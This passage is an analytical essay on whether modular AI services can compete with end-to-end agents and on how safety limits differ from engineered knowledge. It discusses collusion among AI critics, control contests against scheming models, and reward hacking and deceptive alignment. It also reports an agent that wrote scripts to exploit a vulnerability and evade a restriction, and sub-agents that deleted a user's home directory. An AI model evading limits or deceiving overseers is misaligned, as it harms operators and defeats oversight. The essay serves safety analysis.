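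Still, Drexler separates architectures from applications too sharply, because Sutton's reasoning also covers handwritten workflows. Drexler's best defense is that models can propose a workflow's structure, which he would welcome, since planning a workflow is part of the work. The division of labor could then improve as the models do, and the people in charge would mainly have to require a readable plan and limits on what each part may do.

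### Training services together

The rows are less distinct than the table suggests. In an online discussion of the 2019 report, one commenter asked why services couldn't learn from each other's errors. The commenter imagined a language service that supplies a keyboard's auto-correction, a translator and several text classifiers. Each would send back its errors, and the language service would adjust its internal representation to suit them all. For less tidy connections, the commenter suggested treating the services as a stochastic computation graph. This is a diagram of linked calculations, some with random outcomes, in which developers can still estimate how changing one part would affect the final result.

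Developers could train one cluster of services this way and leave the others alone, so a system can fall anywhere between modular and end-to-end. The commenter also conjectured that a whole network of services trained end to end would be equivalent to some agent that maximizes a single measure of value. If so, part of the safety case for services would disappear at some point as developers trained more of the network end to end.

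The researcher who summarized the report broadly agreed, but thought the main problem would be opacity, because the shared representation would come to suit the services and become less interpretable to people. Ought also expects this. Drexler told the researcher that services could use whatever mechanisms a unified agent would use to combine its abilities, including opaque vectors and joint fine-tuning for tasks that come up often. Services linked this way may well perform as well as a unified agent, but every such link makes the system harder to inspect.

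So it matters how many links a good system needs, and Drexler and the researcher disagreed about this. Drexler expected few direct connections between subjects such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, because he thought the tasks had little to do with each other. The researcher suspected that they only look separate because of the limits of human minds. Another commenter proposed testing this by connecting the inner layers of a network that plays Mario to those of one that translates Greek, and seeing whether training makes the connections strong. Language models have shown that one network can hold all these subjects, but not whether learning chemistry makes it any better at Greek.

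The researcher expected integrated systems to win on any given task once there was enough data, computation and model capacity, with harder tasks needing more of all three. At any given time, structured systems would handle the most complex tasks AI could manage, until integrated systems took those over and structured ones moved on to harder tasks. The researcher expected this pattern to hold until AI was a little past human level, and declined to guess what would happen after that. On this view, some decomposed designs will be competitive for a long time, but integrated systems will eventually overtake each one.

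### The cost argument and compound AI systems

Drexler also thinks that specialists are the better buy. The cost of training a language model grows roughly with the number of parameters $N$ multiplied by the amount of training text $T$, and the best amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters. So

$$C \propto N \times T \quad\text{and}\quad T \propto N, \quad\text{which gives}\quad C \propto N^2.$$

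For the cost of training one model with 500 billion parameters, a developer could train $(500/50)^2 = 100$ models with 50 billion parameters each. Together they would have ten times as many parameters as the large model, and each would cost about a tenth as much to run.

Ngo's point about duplicated abilities applies to this comparison, which overstates the specialists' advantage by assuming that their knowledge doesn't overlap. If we treat parameters as a rough measure of knowledge, and half of each small model stores the same general knowledge, the hundred models together hold about five times as much distinct knowledge as the large one. If nine-tenths of each is the same, they hold about 545 billion parameters' worth, only slightly more than the large one.

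Drexler concedes that specialist models also need experts to choose their data and judge their output, and something to coordinate them. He says that training general models on everything has been easier because "capital proves cheaper than time, knowledge, and human coordination", which is close to Sutton's own argument. Drexler expects this to change as AI takes over more of the expert's and the coordinator's work. But his evidence that the industry is already reorganizing is thin, because an AI wrote the paragraph that lists the deployments, and he tells readers not to cite its details as facts.

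Others have made a similar case about whole products. Berkeley AI Research said in February 2024 that state-of-the-art results were "increasingly obtained by compound systems with multiple components", and not only by monolithic models. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* quotes this and makes the stronger claim that such systems have become dominant. Schiestle and Imbrie, in *AI System to Model Innovation*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), define a compound system as a set of distinct components, including at least one AI model and others that handle data in ways no model learned.

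That definition is broad enough to cover a model with a web browser, or *mini-swe-agent*, which is one model with a command line. It also covers OpenAI's Deep Research, although its developers present it as a success for end-to-end training. The success of compound systems therefore shows that models do better with tools, which few people dispute, but not whether separate roles with limited authority are competitive. CSET also recommends watching the groups that spread compound-system innovations for early signs of what frontier models will be able to do. If the innovations keep moving into the models, that fits the first argument at least as well as Drexler's.

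*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) takes seriously a related possibility, "patchwork AGI", in which general capability would first appear in groups of agents with complementary skills, none of them general alone. The paper proposes that agents interact inside controlled markets with audits, reputations and oversight, because agents that are safe individually might still be dangerous as a group.

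### When the orchestrator is the agent

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, large general models understand the whole task and direct the specialists. Drexler admits that an orchestrator "could direct enormous AI resources while in itself having minimal capabilities", which raises Ngo's worry about the overseer again. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) had already raised the possibility that a system made up entirely of specialized tools could acquire the properties of an agent.

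A reader of the 2019 report imagined someone connecting a planning service to an executing service, giving them access to the internet, and asking for a cure for cancer. Both services are bounded, since the planner might think for an hour and the executor only carries out the next step. But the plan could still involve deceiving people who might get in the way. The researcher who had summarized the report first said that such a combination wouldn't have dangerous subgoals, then took it back, because the plan could contain them even if neither service had them. Separating the services gives people a chance to read the plan before anything happens, but someone in a hurry could remove that step. Drexler himself thought it likely that people would build general agents unless something actively prevented it.

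Drexler's other defense is to have systems check each other. He argues that collusion is fragile when it needs many participants, a single defector can expose it, and the participants have different histories and objectives and can't see most of each other's moves. Designers can create these conditions by using several proposers and critics with no memory of earlier rounds. He would also filter the orchestrator's training data to limit what it knows, and give it only selective access to outside resources.

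This fits badly with the cheapest version of Drexler's proposal, in which one general model fills every role. The proposer, the critic and the monitor would then all have the same training, and the 2019 report lists similarity between actors, including shared histories, among the conditions that make collusion easier. Drexler thinks fine-tuning and prompting can make copies of a model differ. That may be true, but two prompts seem unlikely to produce as much independence as two models from different developers. Adding a role may cost almost nothing, as he says, but adding an independent check probably costs more.

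### Training on whole tasks

Drexler's 2023 argument also relied on how basic language models learned at the time, which was by predicting text, not from the results of their own actions. He therefore saw them as intelligence that had no goals and could easily take on a role. He already warned that training models on human ratings of their answers could give them strong and possibly perverse preferences. Developers have since gone much further in training models on the results of their actions, as OpenAI did with Deep Research. Such a model has learned to do the entire job in one kind of setting, so a developer who uses it only as a planner wastes some of that training and may put it in situations it rarely encountered in training.

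Developers can still freeze this model and choose its tools, its permissions and its place in a larger system. But the model will tend to work best in a deployment that resembles its training. If the leading labs mostly reward single agents for finishing long tasks, single agents will improve the most with each new model. Drexler would still be right that training doesn't dictate deployment, but developers would deploy single agents because they work better.

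*Framework for a Hypercapable World* responds to the concern about danger by arguing that goal-directed behavior learned from tasks is a capability a system applies to tasks, with no long-term goal behind it. This is a prediction about how training generalizes, and Drexler still counts reward hacking and deceptive alignment (when a model only appears to share its developers' goals) among the real risks. The argument doesn't help show that decomposed systems can stay competitive.

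That would require developers to train models for their roles as well, for instance by rewarding a critic for finding real faults or an orchestrator for delegating well. Somebody then has to decide what counts as good criticism or good delegation, so expert judgment returns as a training target. If developers instead reward every role for the final result, they avoid that problem, but they are again training the services together and lose readability as a result.

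## The case that safety constraints are not the knowledge Sutton warned about

Drexler accepts Sutton's lesson but applies it only to how people build each part. Another reply is that the lesson never applied to safety limits. In Sutton's cases, researchers added structure to improve results, and it lost its value once search or learning had enough computation to do better. But a company can still want a person to approve large refunds, however good its refund agent becomes.

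### Heuristics, rules and limits

Suppose a programmer gives a chess program a small bonus for every rook on an open file (a column with no pawns on it), because strong players say that rooks belong there. This rule of thumb is engineered domain knowledge, and it helps a weak program. But a program trained on millions of games will learn when an open file matters, and the fixed bonus will then hinder it.

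The program also contains the rules of chess, but Sutton's complaint fits them poorly. The rules of a game are tiny compared with the skill of playing it well. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that the nine rules of Go fit on one page of code, while strong play takes a large neural network. The rules also become more useful with more computation, because a program can use them to generate more practice games.

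A program can use a game's rules to work out which position follows a move, though a system can also learn that for itself, as MuZero did. But the rules also determine which moves are legal, and learning can't change that, so a chess program can't improve its play by moving a bishop sideways.

A spending limit also defines what is allowed. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, give the example of a company rule that refunds above $50 require approval. With more training, an agent might learn which customers deserve a refund and even predict what the approver will say, but training can't give it the authority to approve refunds, because the company decides who has that authority. Miessler makes a similar point about harnesses in *The Answer to the Harness Question*, where he argues that AI companies can train models to carry out tasks well, but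 a user's own aims and constraints have to come from outside the model every time.

The comparison with chess is weak because an illegal move can't win a chess game, but an agent that ignores its spending limit does pay the refund, and sometimes paying it would have been the right thing to do. So a spending limit can lead to a worse outcome in a way that the rules of chess can't.

### Four questions to ask about a structure

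Most structure is harder to classify than a bonus for rooks. These questions help:

1. What is the structure for, doing the task better or preventing harm?
2. Does its value fall as the model improves?
3. Does it restrict how the system reasons, or only what it does?
4. Can someone check that it is working without knowing how to solve the task?

| Structure | Purpose | Value as models improve | What it restricts | Can an outsider check it? |
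|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a rook on an open file | Stronger play | Falls | Reasoning | No |
| Fixed order of "locate, repair, test" | Better patches | Tends to fall | Reasoning | No |
| Approval for refunds above $50 | Preventing losses | Mostly holds | Actions | Yes |
| Executor may write only to files named in the plan | Preventing damage | Holds unless the model finds a way around it | Actions | Yes |
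| Planner must write a plan that people can read | Oversight | Unclear | Partly reasoning | Partly |

The most important question about a structure is what it is for, but it can have more than one purpose. The fixed steps in *Agentless* exist to produce good patches, and they also happen to let a person inspect the work after each step. If an agent that chooses its own steps starts writing better patches, inspection will be the only reason left to keep the fixed steps.

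Structure added for performance sometimes stays useful as models improve, so lasting value doesn't prove that a structure is a safety constraint. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed another 80. One interviewee cited Sutton and said that mechanisms the team had added for a weaker model became "shackles" when the model improved. Another expected context compression and fast verification, neither of which exists mainly for safety, to outlast the next model release, while shallow scaffolding might not.

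Safety limits can lose value too, but usually because the model gets better at evading them. Anthropic found this with a design that ran Claude's code in the same container as its access credentials. The engineers put the credentials out of the code's reach rather than take the obvious step of narrowing what each one allowed. Narrowing them would have built in an assumption about what Claude couldn't do with a limited credential, and Claude keeps getting smarter. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described an agent in a production system that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and got past a restriction on broadcasting messages. When a model can evade a limit, developers need a stronger one, whereas they should delete a heuristic that stops helping.

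Whether a structure restricts reasoning or actions depends partly on where developers enforce it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an office assistant whose environment rejects any email to an outsider that the user hasn't confirmed, and any action on more than 100 items at once. The assistant can reason freely but can't delete a thousand files at once. Other rules only reduce its reward in training, for example when it sends a draft without showing a preview. An instruction in a prompt gives much weaker protection than a limit in the environment. In another incident from Lyu and colleagues' interviews, thousands of sub-agents ran out of room for their instructions, lost them, and deleted a user's home directory.

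The best evidence on checking comes from Hong and colleagues, who reviewed the rules for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules that applied to the agents' behavior, or 74%. Of those 93, 88 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. An AI model wrote the medical rules, so the exact share doesn't mean much, but many useful limits clearly require no theory of how to do the task.

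In the same study, with the airline rules only in the prompt, GPT-4o broke at least one code-checkable rule in 52% of runs and GPT-5 did so in 20%. With code that rejects forbidden calls, the rate is zero by construction. Both models are now old, and current ones probably break fewer rules. Better models made heuristics redundant, but these checks would still be useful even if they hardly ever fired. They take little effort to keep, and a company that can't accept a single wrong payment needs to know that one is impossible, not just rare.

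The distinction is weaker for the remaining 33 rules. One says that the agent shouldn't offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which requires judging what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues mention a checkable version that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but it would turn away many people who had asked in other words. Vague requirements are also common. In their review of 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents, 85% stated no verifiable rule.

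### Safety methods that improve with computation

A list of forbidden phrases for catching harmful requests has a safety purpose, but it consists of its writer's beliefs about what harmful requests look like. A learned classifier will probably beat it. So Sutton's argument applies to safety work that depends on judgment, though not to a spending limit.

Jesse Hoogland, a safety researcher, accepts this in *The Sweet Lesson*, which argues that solutions to AI safety should improve with more computation. One example is debate, in which AI assistants argue against each other before a judge, using a protocol meant to give people more confidence in the answer as the debate gets longer and deeper. Another is AI control, where researchers run a contest between a team attacking a system's safeguards and a team defending them. A longer contest gives a better estimate of how likely a scheming model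 would be to succeed. Stephen McAleer made a similar claim about training in a talk that Brown (2025) presented in *High-Compute Alignment & Control*. He expects deception to become more worrying as developers put more computation into reinforcement learning, and doubts that simpler models can monitor the result.

Hoogland adds that a method must not only improve with computation but also be safe in the ideal limit of unlimited computation and data, because a method that converges on the wrong thing will only get there faster. Theorists therefore have to work out what a method converges on, and experimenters have to check whether real systems meet the theory's conditions.

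Some readers doubted that this was new, since researchers already talk about "scalable" oversight. The reply was that scalable oversight means extending human-level supervision to systems more capable than people, which often involves turning computation into safety but doesn't have to. Another commenter raised a more useful complication about reward models, which developers often train against. A reward model is a second network that predicts how people would rate a model's answers. Training harder against a fixed reward model keeps raising the predicted rating, but at some point the real quality falls. A larger reward model reduces the gap between the two.

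So it matters which component gets the computation. This is an argument for separate roles, because a developer with a separate critic or monitor can choose to give it more computation. When a single agent both acts and checks itself, the same training tends to improve both abilities, and nothing guarantees that the checking improves as fast as the acting.

### Scientist AI

Hoogland's list also includes Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, proposed with colleagues in the 2025 paper that discusses Go. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would not pursue goals. One component generates theories that explain the data, and another uses the theories to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight by Bayes' rule,

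$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory}) \times P(\text{theory}),$$

and simpler theories start with a higher probability. An answer is then an average over the theories, by weight.

For a given set of data and starting probabilities, this calculation has one correct result. Training moves the network toward that result, so a bigger network and longer training should bring it closer. The network can also practice on examples generated from its own theories, so developers can add computation without collecting more data. Bengio and colleagues conclude that "more computation means better and more trustworthy answers". They say language models, by contrast, have become more inclined to deceive as developers trained them with more computation. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block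 the action if that probability exceeded a threshold.

The paper acknowledges several difficulties. The system might never think of the right theory, much as a person with only an altimeter might miss whole mountains. As of early 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on small theories in particular domains. Computation can't supply facts missing from the data, so the ideal limit is safe only if the data contain enough to recognize the danger.

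A formal argument followed in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask how likely training is to produce a predictor that is dangerous even behind its guardrail. Their answer is

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training begins, in any group of predictors that do equally well on the training objective. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

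Those numbers are invented, and the argument depends on the real ones being small. Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, which a random predictor is very unlikely to give. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, says that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, with no trade-off between them. But the proof covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of any agent built on it. It also doesn't show whether the predictor would match a leading language model trained at the same cost.

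*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises the question of why anyone would still use an untrusted agent if the guardrail has to be as intelligent as the agent it oversees. A possible answer is that predicting harm and getting work done are different skills, but that hasn't been shown at scale.

### What the limits cost and where they go

A useful safety limit will sometimes block an action that would have worked. Its defenders can argue that this lost performance behaves differently from the loss a heuristic causes. The bonus for rooks falls further behind as learning improves, because it distorts every position with an open file. The refund rule affects only refunds above $50. If those are 5% of the total, the other 95% get the full benefit of a better model. Developers can also train the agent with the limit in place, so that it learns to work within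 it as well as possible. In Hong and colleagues' tests, agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them.

The objection still applies to human approval, because Gwern's point about delays holds and the approver will catch fewer mistakes as an agent's judgment improves. Somebody will eventually ask whether the limit should be $500, which is a reasonable question, but raising it is still the company's decision.

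The objection about boundaries is stronger. Any choice of where to divide a system is a guess about the task, so a division made for safety can turn out to be engineered domain knowledge. Hong and colleagues unintentionally give an example. An airline rule requires the agent to get the customer's details before discussing the trip, and code could enforce it by giving each stage to a separate sub-agent. That would be a fixed workflow, too rigid for a customer who started with the trip.

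Safety constraints best avoid Sutton's objection when they limit what each component may do instead of prescribing the steps it takes. A company can have different people handle payments and audits without a theory of how to do either job well. Similarly, an executor that can write only to approved files leaves the planner free to diagnose a bug in any way. But separating the planner from the executor assumes that someone can form a useful plan before the work starts. Sometimes a programmer learns what the fix should be only by trying one, and then the boundary is in the wrong place. Sutton's warning therefore doesn't apply to permissions and spending limits, but it does apply to fixed workflows and partly applies to the planner-executor split.

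### Limits on reasoning, and who chooses

Many safety designs restrict how a system reasons as well as what it does. In Scientist AI, for example, the core network can use whatever internal representations it learns, but any step-by-step reasoning has to take the form of explicit statements in natural language, each with a probability. Bengio and colleagues accept that some of the system's knowledge might not fit into such statements. They argue that the restriction will still be worthwhile, because theories that people can read tend to be short and to apply in many places. The 2025 paper supports the general approach by noting that people need far less data than today's models.

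That is close to what Sutton meant by "how we think we think". A defender can reply that people choose only the form of the theories and the system finds their content, much as modern vision networks keep convolution and learn everything else. The reply is reasonable, but the form is still a bet about which kind of reasoning works, and the 2026 paper describes its key assumptions here as still needing testing. Any rule that parts must exchange readable messages is a similar bet, so the reply doesn't rebut Ngo's prediction that such rules will hurt performance.

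Even a perfect distinction between constraint and knowledge might not matter in the market. Users who compare two agents see speed, price and results, and a structure that slows an agent down counts against it whether it was added for safety or to encode human knowledge. Some of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that teams held back safeguards that might reduce performance, and one described running "with our eyes closed" for efficiency. Bengio and colleagues think that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems, and that global coordination is the only way out.

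This objection is weakest where the harm falls on the buyer. An airline that pays for wrong refunds wants a refund limit and may refuse to buy an agent without one. Where the harm would fall mostly on other people, buyers have much less reason to pay for prevention, and the distinction doesn't change that. It can help a regulator, however, because the law can require a limit that an outsider can check.

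Scientist AI faces a further handicap because, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes, designs with built-in safety guarantees mostly depart from the standard recipe for training leading models and may not benefit from each improvement to it. Public money has made up for some of this. The governments of Canada and Germany have given LawZero C$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). For now, LawZero wants to build a guardrail that attaches to other companies' models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Customers could then keep the model they prefer, and the guardrail would only have to be cheap and accurate enough to be worth adding.

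## What happened to hand-built pipelines in speech, translation, games and mathematics

All three positions rely on a history that Sutton covers in a few paragraphs. He records which approach won in each field but gives little detail about what happened to the components of the losing systems, which designers of modular systems need to know. He discusses speech recognition, chess and Go, but not translation or olympiad mathematics, which went through similar changes.

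### Speech recognition

Sutton describes a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defense research agency, in which statistical systems based on hidden Markov models beat systems based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of unseen states, each of which produces a short stretch of sound, and it learns from recordings how likely each state and sound is. Over the following decades, engineers added so many handmade parts to the statistical systems that they became pipelines themselves, and these were later beaten too.

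*End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) divides the classical system into four main components: feature extraction, an acoustic model, a language model and a search. Suppose someone says "a sharp knife". Feature extraction turns each short slice of audio into a list of numbers. The acoustic model estimates which phonemes (basic speech sounds) fit those numbers, and a pronunciation dictionary lists "knife" as the sounds n, ay and f. The language model, trained on text, rates "a sharp knife" as more likely than "a sharp life". The search then looks for the word sequence with the best combined score. *No Need for a Lexicon* (2017) notes that engineers trained the acoustic, pronunciation and language models separately and curated the dictionary by hand. They also needed a step to convert between spoken and written forms, such as "twenty dollars" and "$20".

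Neural networks took over speech recognition in two stages. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) recounts that they first replaced one statistical method inside the acoustic model, while engineers kept all the other components. Later, a single network began turning audio directly into text, partly because tuning each component separately does not guarantee the best overall system. Prabhavalkar and colleagues say that deep learning cut word errors by more than half, but that figure compares systems with and without deep learning, so it doesn't isolate the gain from merging the components.

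One of the early single-network methods, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), does without the dictionary. For each slice of audio, the network outputs either a letter or a blank, and a rule merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. For the word "see", the output might be s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank, which reduces to "see". Training adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that reduce to the right word, so nobody has to mark where each letter begins. CTC still has some built-in structure, since letters have to come out in the order in which people say them, whereas other networks learn that order from data.

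Learned sound features also replaced handmade ones. In a blog post on examples of the bitter lesson, Nottingham cites wav2vec 2.0, a 2020 system that learns its own representation of raw audio, and remarks that this representation corresponds to human phonemes. So phonemes were a useful idea, but people didn't need to build them into the network.

The language model has lasted longer. Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, added a separate language model to a modern single-network recognizer and cut its errors from 5.00% of words to 3.88%, on a collection of read English speech called LibriSpeech. They also measured how much the quality of the language model matters, using the relation

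$$\log(\text{WER}) = \alpha \log(\text{PPL}) + \beta.$$

WER is the word error rate, and PPL is perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the language model is about what comes next. On one of the harder LibriSpeech test sets, $\alpha$ was 0.267 for the better language models, so halving the perplexity cuts errors by about 17%, since $2^{-0.267} \approx 0.83$. On a set of Spanish recordings, $\alpha$ was 0.046, so halving the perplexity cuts errors by about 3%.

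Zeineldeen and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the amount of extra text. The English language model was trained on about 80 times as many words as the recognizer's transcripts contained, and the Spanish one on about six times as many. A separate part is worth keeping when it contains information that the main network had no chance to learn. Single networks also learn an internal language model from transcripts. In one of Zeineldeen and colleagues' tests, the external model stopped helping at about the point where it was no better than the internal one. Many recent systems leave out the external model because the gain can be small when the recognizer is strong, and recognition is simpler and faster without it.

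### Translation

From the early 2000s until about 2016, the leading translation systems worked with phrases. Software aligned the words in millions of sentences with the words in their human translations, and extracted a table of phrase pairs with a probability for each. A reordering model scored changes in word order, and a language model scored how natural the output was. A search program built the translation phrase by phrase and tracked which source words it had covered. The numbers all came from data, but people had decided that translation consists of cutting a sentence into phrases, replacing each with a translation, and rearranging them.

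Google replaced this design in 2016 with a network that reads the source sentence and generates the translation one piece of a word at a time. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, reported that the network reduced translation errors by 60% on average, measuring errors as the shortfall from human translators, as scored by people from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, the phrase-based system scored 4.885, the network 5.428 and human translators 5.504, so the network closed 87% of the gap. The test sentences were isolated and fairly simple, which probably made the network look better than it was, but the improvement was large in every language pair tested.

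The phrase table, the alignments and the reordering model disappeared. The search survived in reduced form as beam search, which keeps a handful of the most promising partial translations at each step. Google's version even had a handwritten formula that penalized translations that failed to cover part of the source sentence, much like the old record of covered words. General language models can now also translate, with no component devoted to the task.

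### Chess and Go

Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop, has been at or near the top of computer chess for over a decade. Until 2020 it judged positions with a formula that experts had written using chess concepts, such as a bonus for a rook on an open file. Alpha-beta search applied the formula to positions many moves ahead, and abandoned a line of play as soon as it found a reply that made the line worse than an alternative it had already examined.

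In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that could replace its hand-written evaluation formula. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports gains of 93 and 89 Elo points in two tests. (A program rated 100 points above its opponent should score about 64% of the available points.) The developers kept the search, so the network had to be fast enough for it. Because a typical move changes only a few of the network's inputs, its designers had the program update most of the calculation instead of repeating it. According to the announcement of version 18, Stockfish can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. The developers deleted the old formula in 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the project documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post.

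Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) note in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that Stockfish's neural network initially learned from the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish that used human heuristics. Later versions learned from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. For version 19, Stockfish used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions. The human heuristics are therefore mostly gone from both the training data and the program.

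People still design some of the inputs to Stockfish's neural network. Version 18 added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and version 19 removed some of these as redundant and added others for pairs of pawns. Developers have also added structure and later removed it. Version 16.1 had a second, smaller network for easily decided positions, which version 19 removed because it had played some positions badly.

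#### Handmade rules that computation selects

Stockfish's search also contains many rules of thumb. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, which describes an older version used to test processors, mentions advanced move ordering, searching interesting lines more deeply, and cutting doubtful lines short. On a simple reading of Sutton, these human beliefs about how to play chess should have been a dead end.

Whether a rule stays in the program depends on Fishtest, a testing system that runs on volunteers' computers. For example, a developer who thinks the program should look less deeply at a certain kind of move submits a change. The volunteers' computers then play the changed version against the current one until the result is statistically significant, according to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project tests more than 10,000 possible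 improvements a year this way. By November 2026, Fishtest had played more than 10 billion games, using over 20,900 years of processor time.

Developers use computation to choose which rules to keep. This is partly what Sutton asked for, although people still propose the rules. It also explains why a hand-tuned component could keep up with rivals that learn. Faster computers let the developers test more ideas and detect smaller gains, so the rules improve with computation.

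#### Stockfish against Leela

Leela's network is much larger than Stockfish's and takes longer to judge each position, and its different kind of search examines far fewer positions. Leela has a stronger claim than Stockfish to be the system that Sutton's lesson favors. It beat Stockfish in two season finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), in 2019 and 2020. Stockfish has won every season since, and it did not yet have a network when it won the first of these in mid-2020. In the 2025 final, Stockfish scored 57.5 points out of 100 against Leela, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. In 2026 Leela missed the final, and Stockfish beat a newcomer called Reckless by 59 to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

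The size of Stockfish's lead depends on the test. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a rating list from April 2026 with Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. That 208-point gap implies that Stockfish would score about 77% against Leela, well above its score in the 2025 final. Hardware probably explains some of the difference between the two results, because a large network gains more from powerful graphics processors. Leela has also won shorter TCEC events, including a cup and two tournaments in which it finished ahead of Stockfish.

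Those three wins came after Leela's developers changed its network design, a change that can be read as evidence for or against Sutton. Monroe and colleagues describe a network that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and learns how strongly squares should influence one another in a given position. It made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger than a convolutional network of about the same size did. (Stockfish gained about 46 points in 14 months of development between versions 16 and 17.) Monroe and colleagues conclude that it helps to fit a network's design to the structure of the problem, which seems to count against Sutton. But the change also replaced a rigid assumption with a more flexible one, because convolution assumes that neighboring squares matter most, while the new network can learn that a bishop in one corner may affect the opposite corner.

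#### Whether a network can replace search

Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters to play chess without search, using about 15 billion Stockfish evaluations of possible moves. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. In their own tournament among programs, which uses a different scale, it scored 2299. Leela scored 2418 when it chose the move that led to the position its network rated highest, and 2858 when it could also run 400 simulated lines of play. The same addition of search raised AlphaZero's score from 1992 to 2470. Search therefore added roughly 450 points to each, although the amount of search was small by tournament standards.

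Networks do take over some of the work of search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found signs of look-ahead to future moves inside Leela's network. Even so, both top programs still search, and they use better networks to improve that search.

Go went through the same change faster. Early programs relied on patterns and rules taken from expert play. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games and then by playing itself, but it still used some handmade inputs. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the human games and handmade inputs and kept the rules of Go and the search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) gave it an Elo rating of 5185 with search and 3055 without, which made the version without search weaker than the AlphaGo that beat Lee.

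### Olympiad mathematics

Google DeepMind ran two specialized systems on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof worked in Lean, a programming language in which proofs are code and a small, trusted program checks every step. It combined a language model with the learning method from AlphaZero, and trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. It paired a language model that suggested extra points and lines to draw with a hand-built deduction engine that worked out what followed from them.

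Together they solved all but the two combinatorics problems out of six, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems for 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, without the human translators, deduction engine or formal language used the year before. This is probably the quickest example of Sutton's pattern in any of these fields, although specialized systems hadn't fallen behind in score. The startup Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle also solved five of the 2025 problems,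 using a search for Lean proofs, a model that reasoned informally about possible intermediate results, and a separate geometry solver.

Lean then returned as a tool for checking proofs. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both have Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson notes in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Of the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted that October, about 45% came with computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics. AlphaProof had to do all its reasoning in Lean, whereas a general model can reason in any form and then produce a Lean version for checking.

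A proof checker like Lean remains useful as models improve because it is simple enough to trust no matter who wrote the proof, and it becomes more useful as models write more proofs than mathematicians have time to read. Lean confirms only that the conclusion follows from the definitions, so a person still has to check that the formal statement means what the authors say it means.

### Which parts lasted

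| Field | Parts that learned networks absorbed | Parts that stayed separate |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Sound features, phonemes, pronunciation dictionary | Search over word sequences, and in some systems a language model |
| Translation | Phrase table, word alignments, reordering model | Beam search |
| Chess | Handwritten evaluation | Rules, search, testing by play |
| Go | Expert patterns, records of human games | Rules, search |
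| Olympiad mathematics | Geometry engine and formal working language, in the general models | Lean, as a check on finished proofs |

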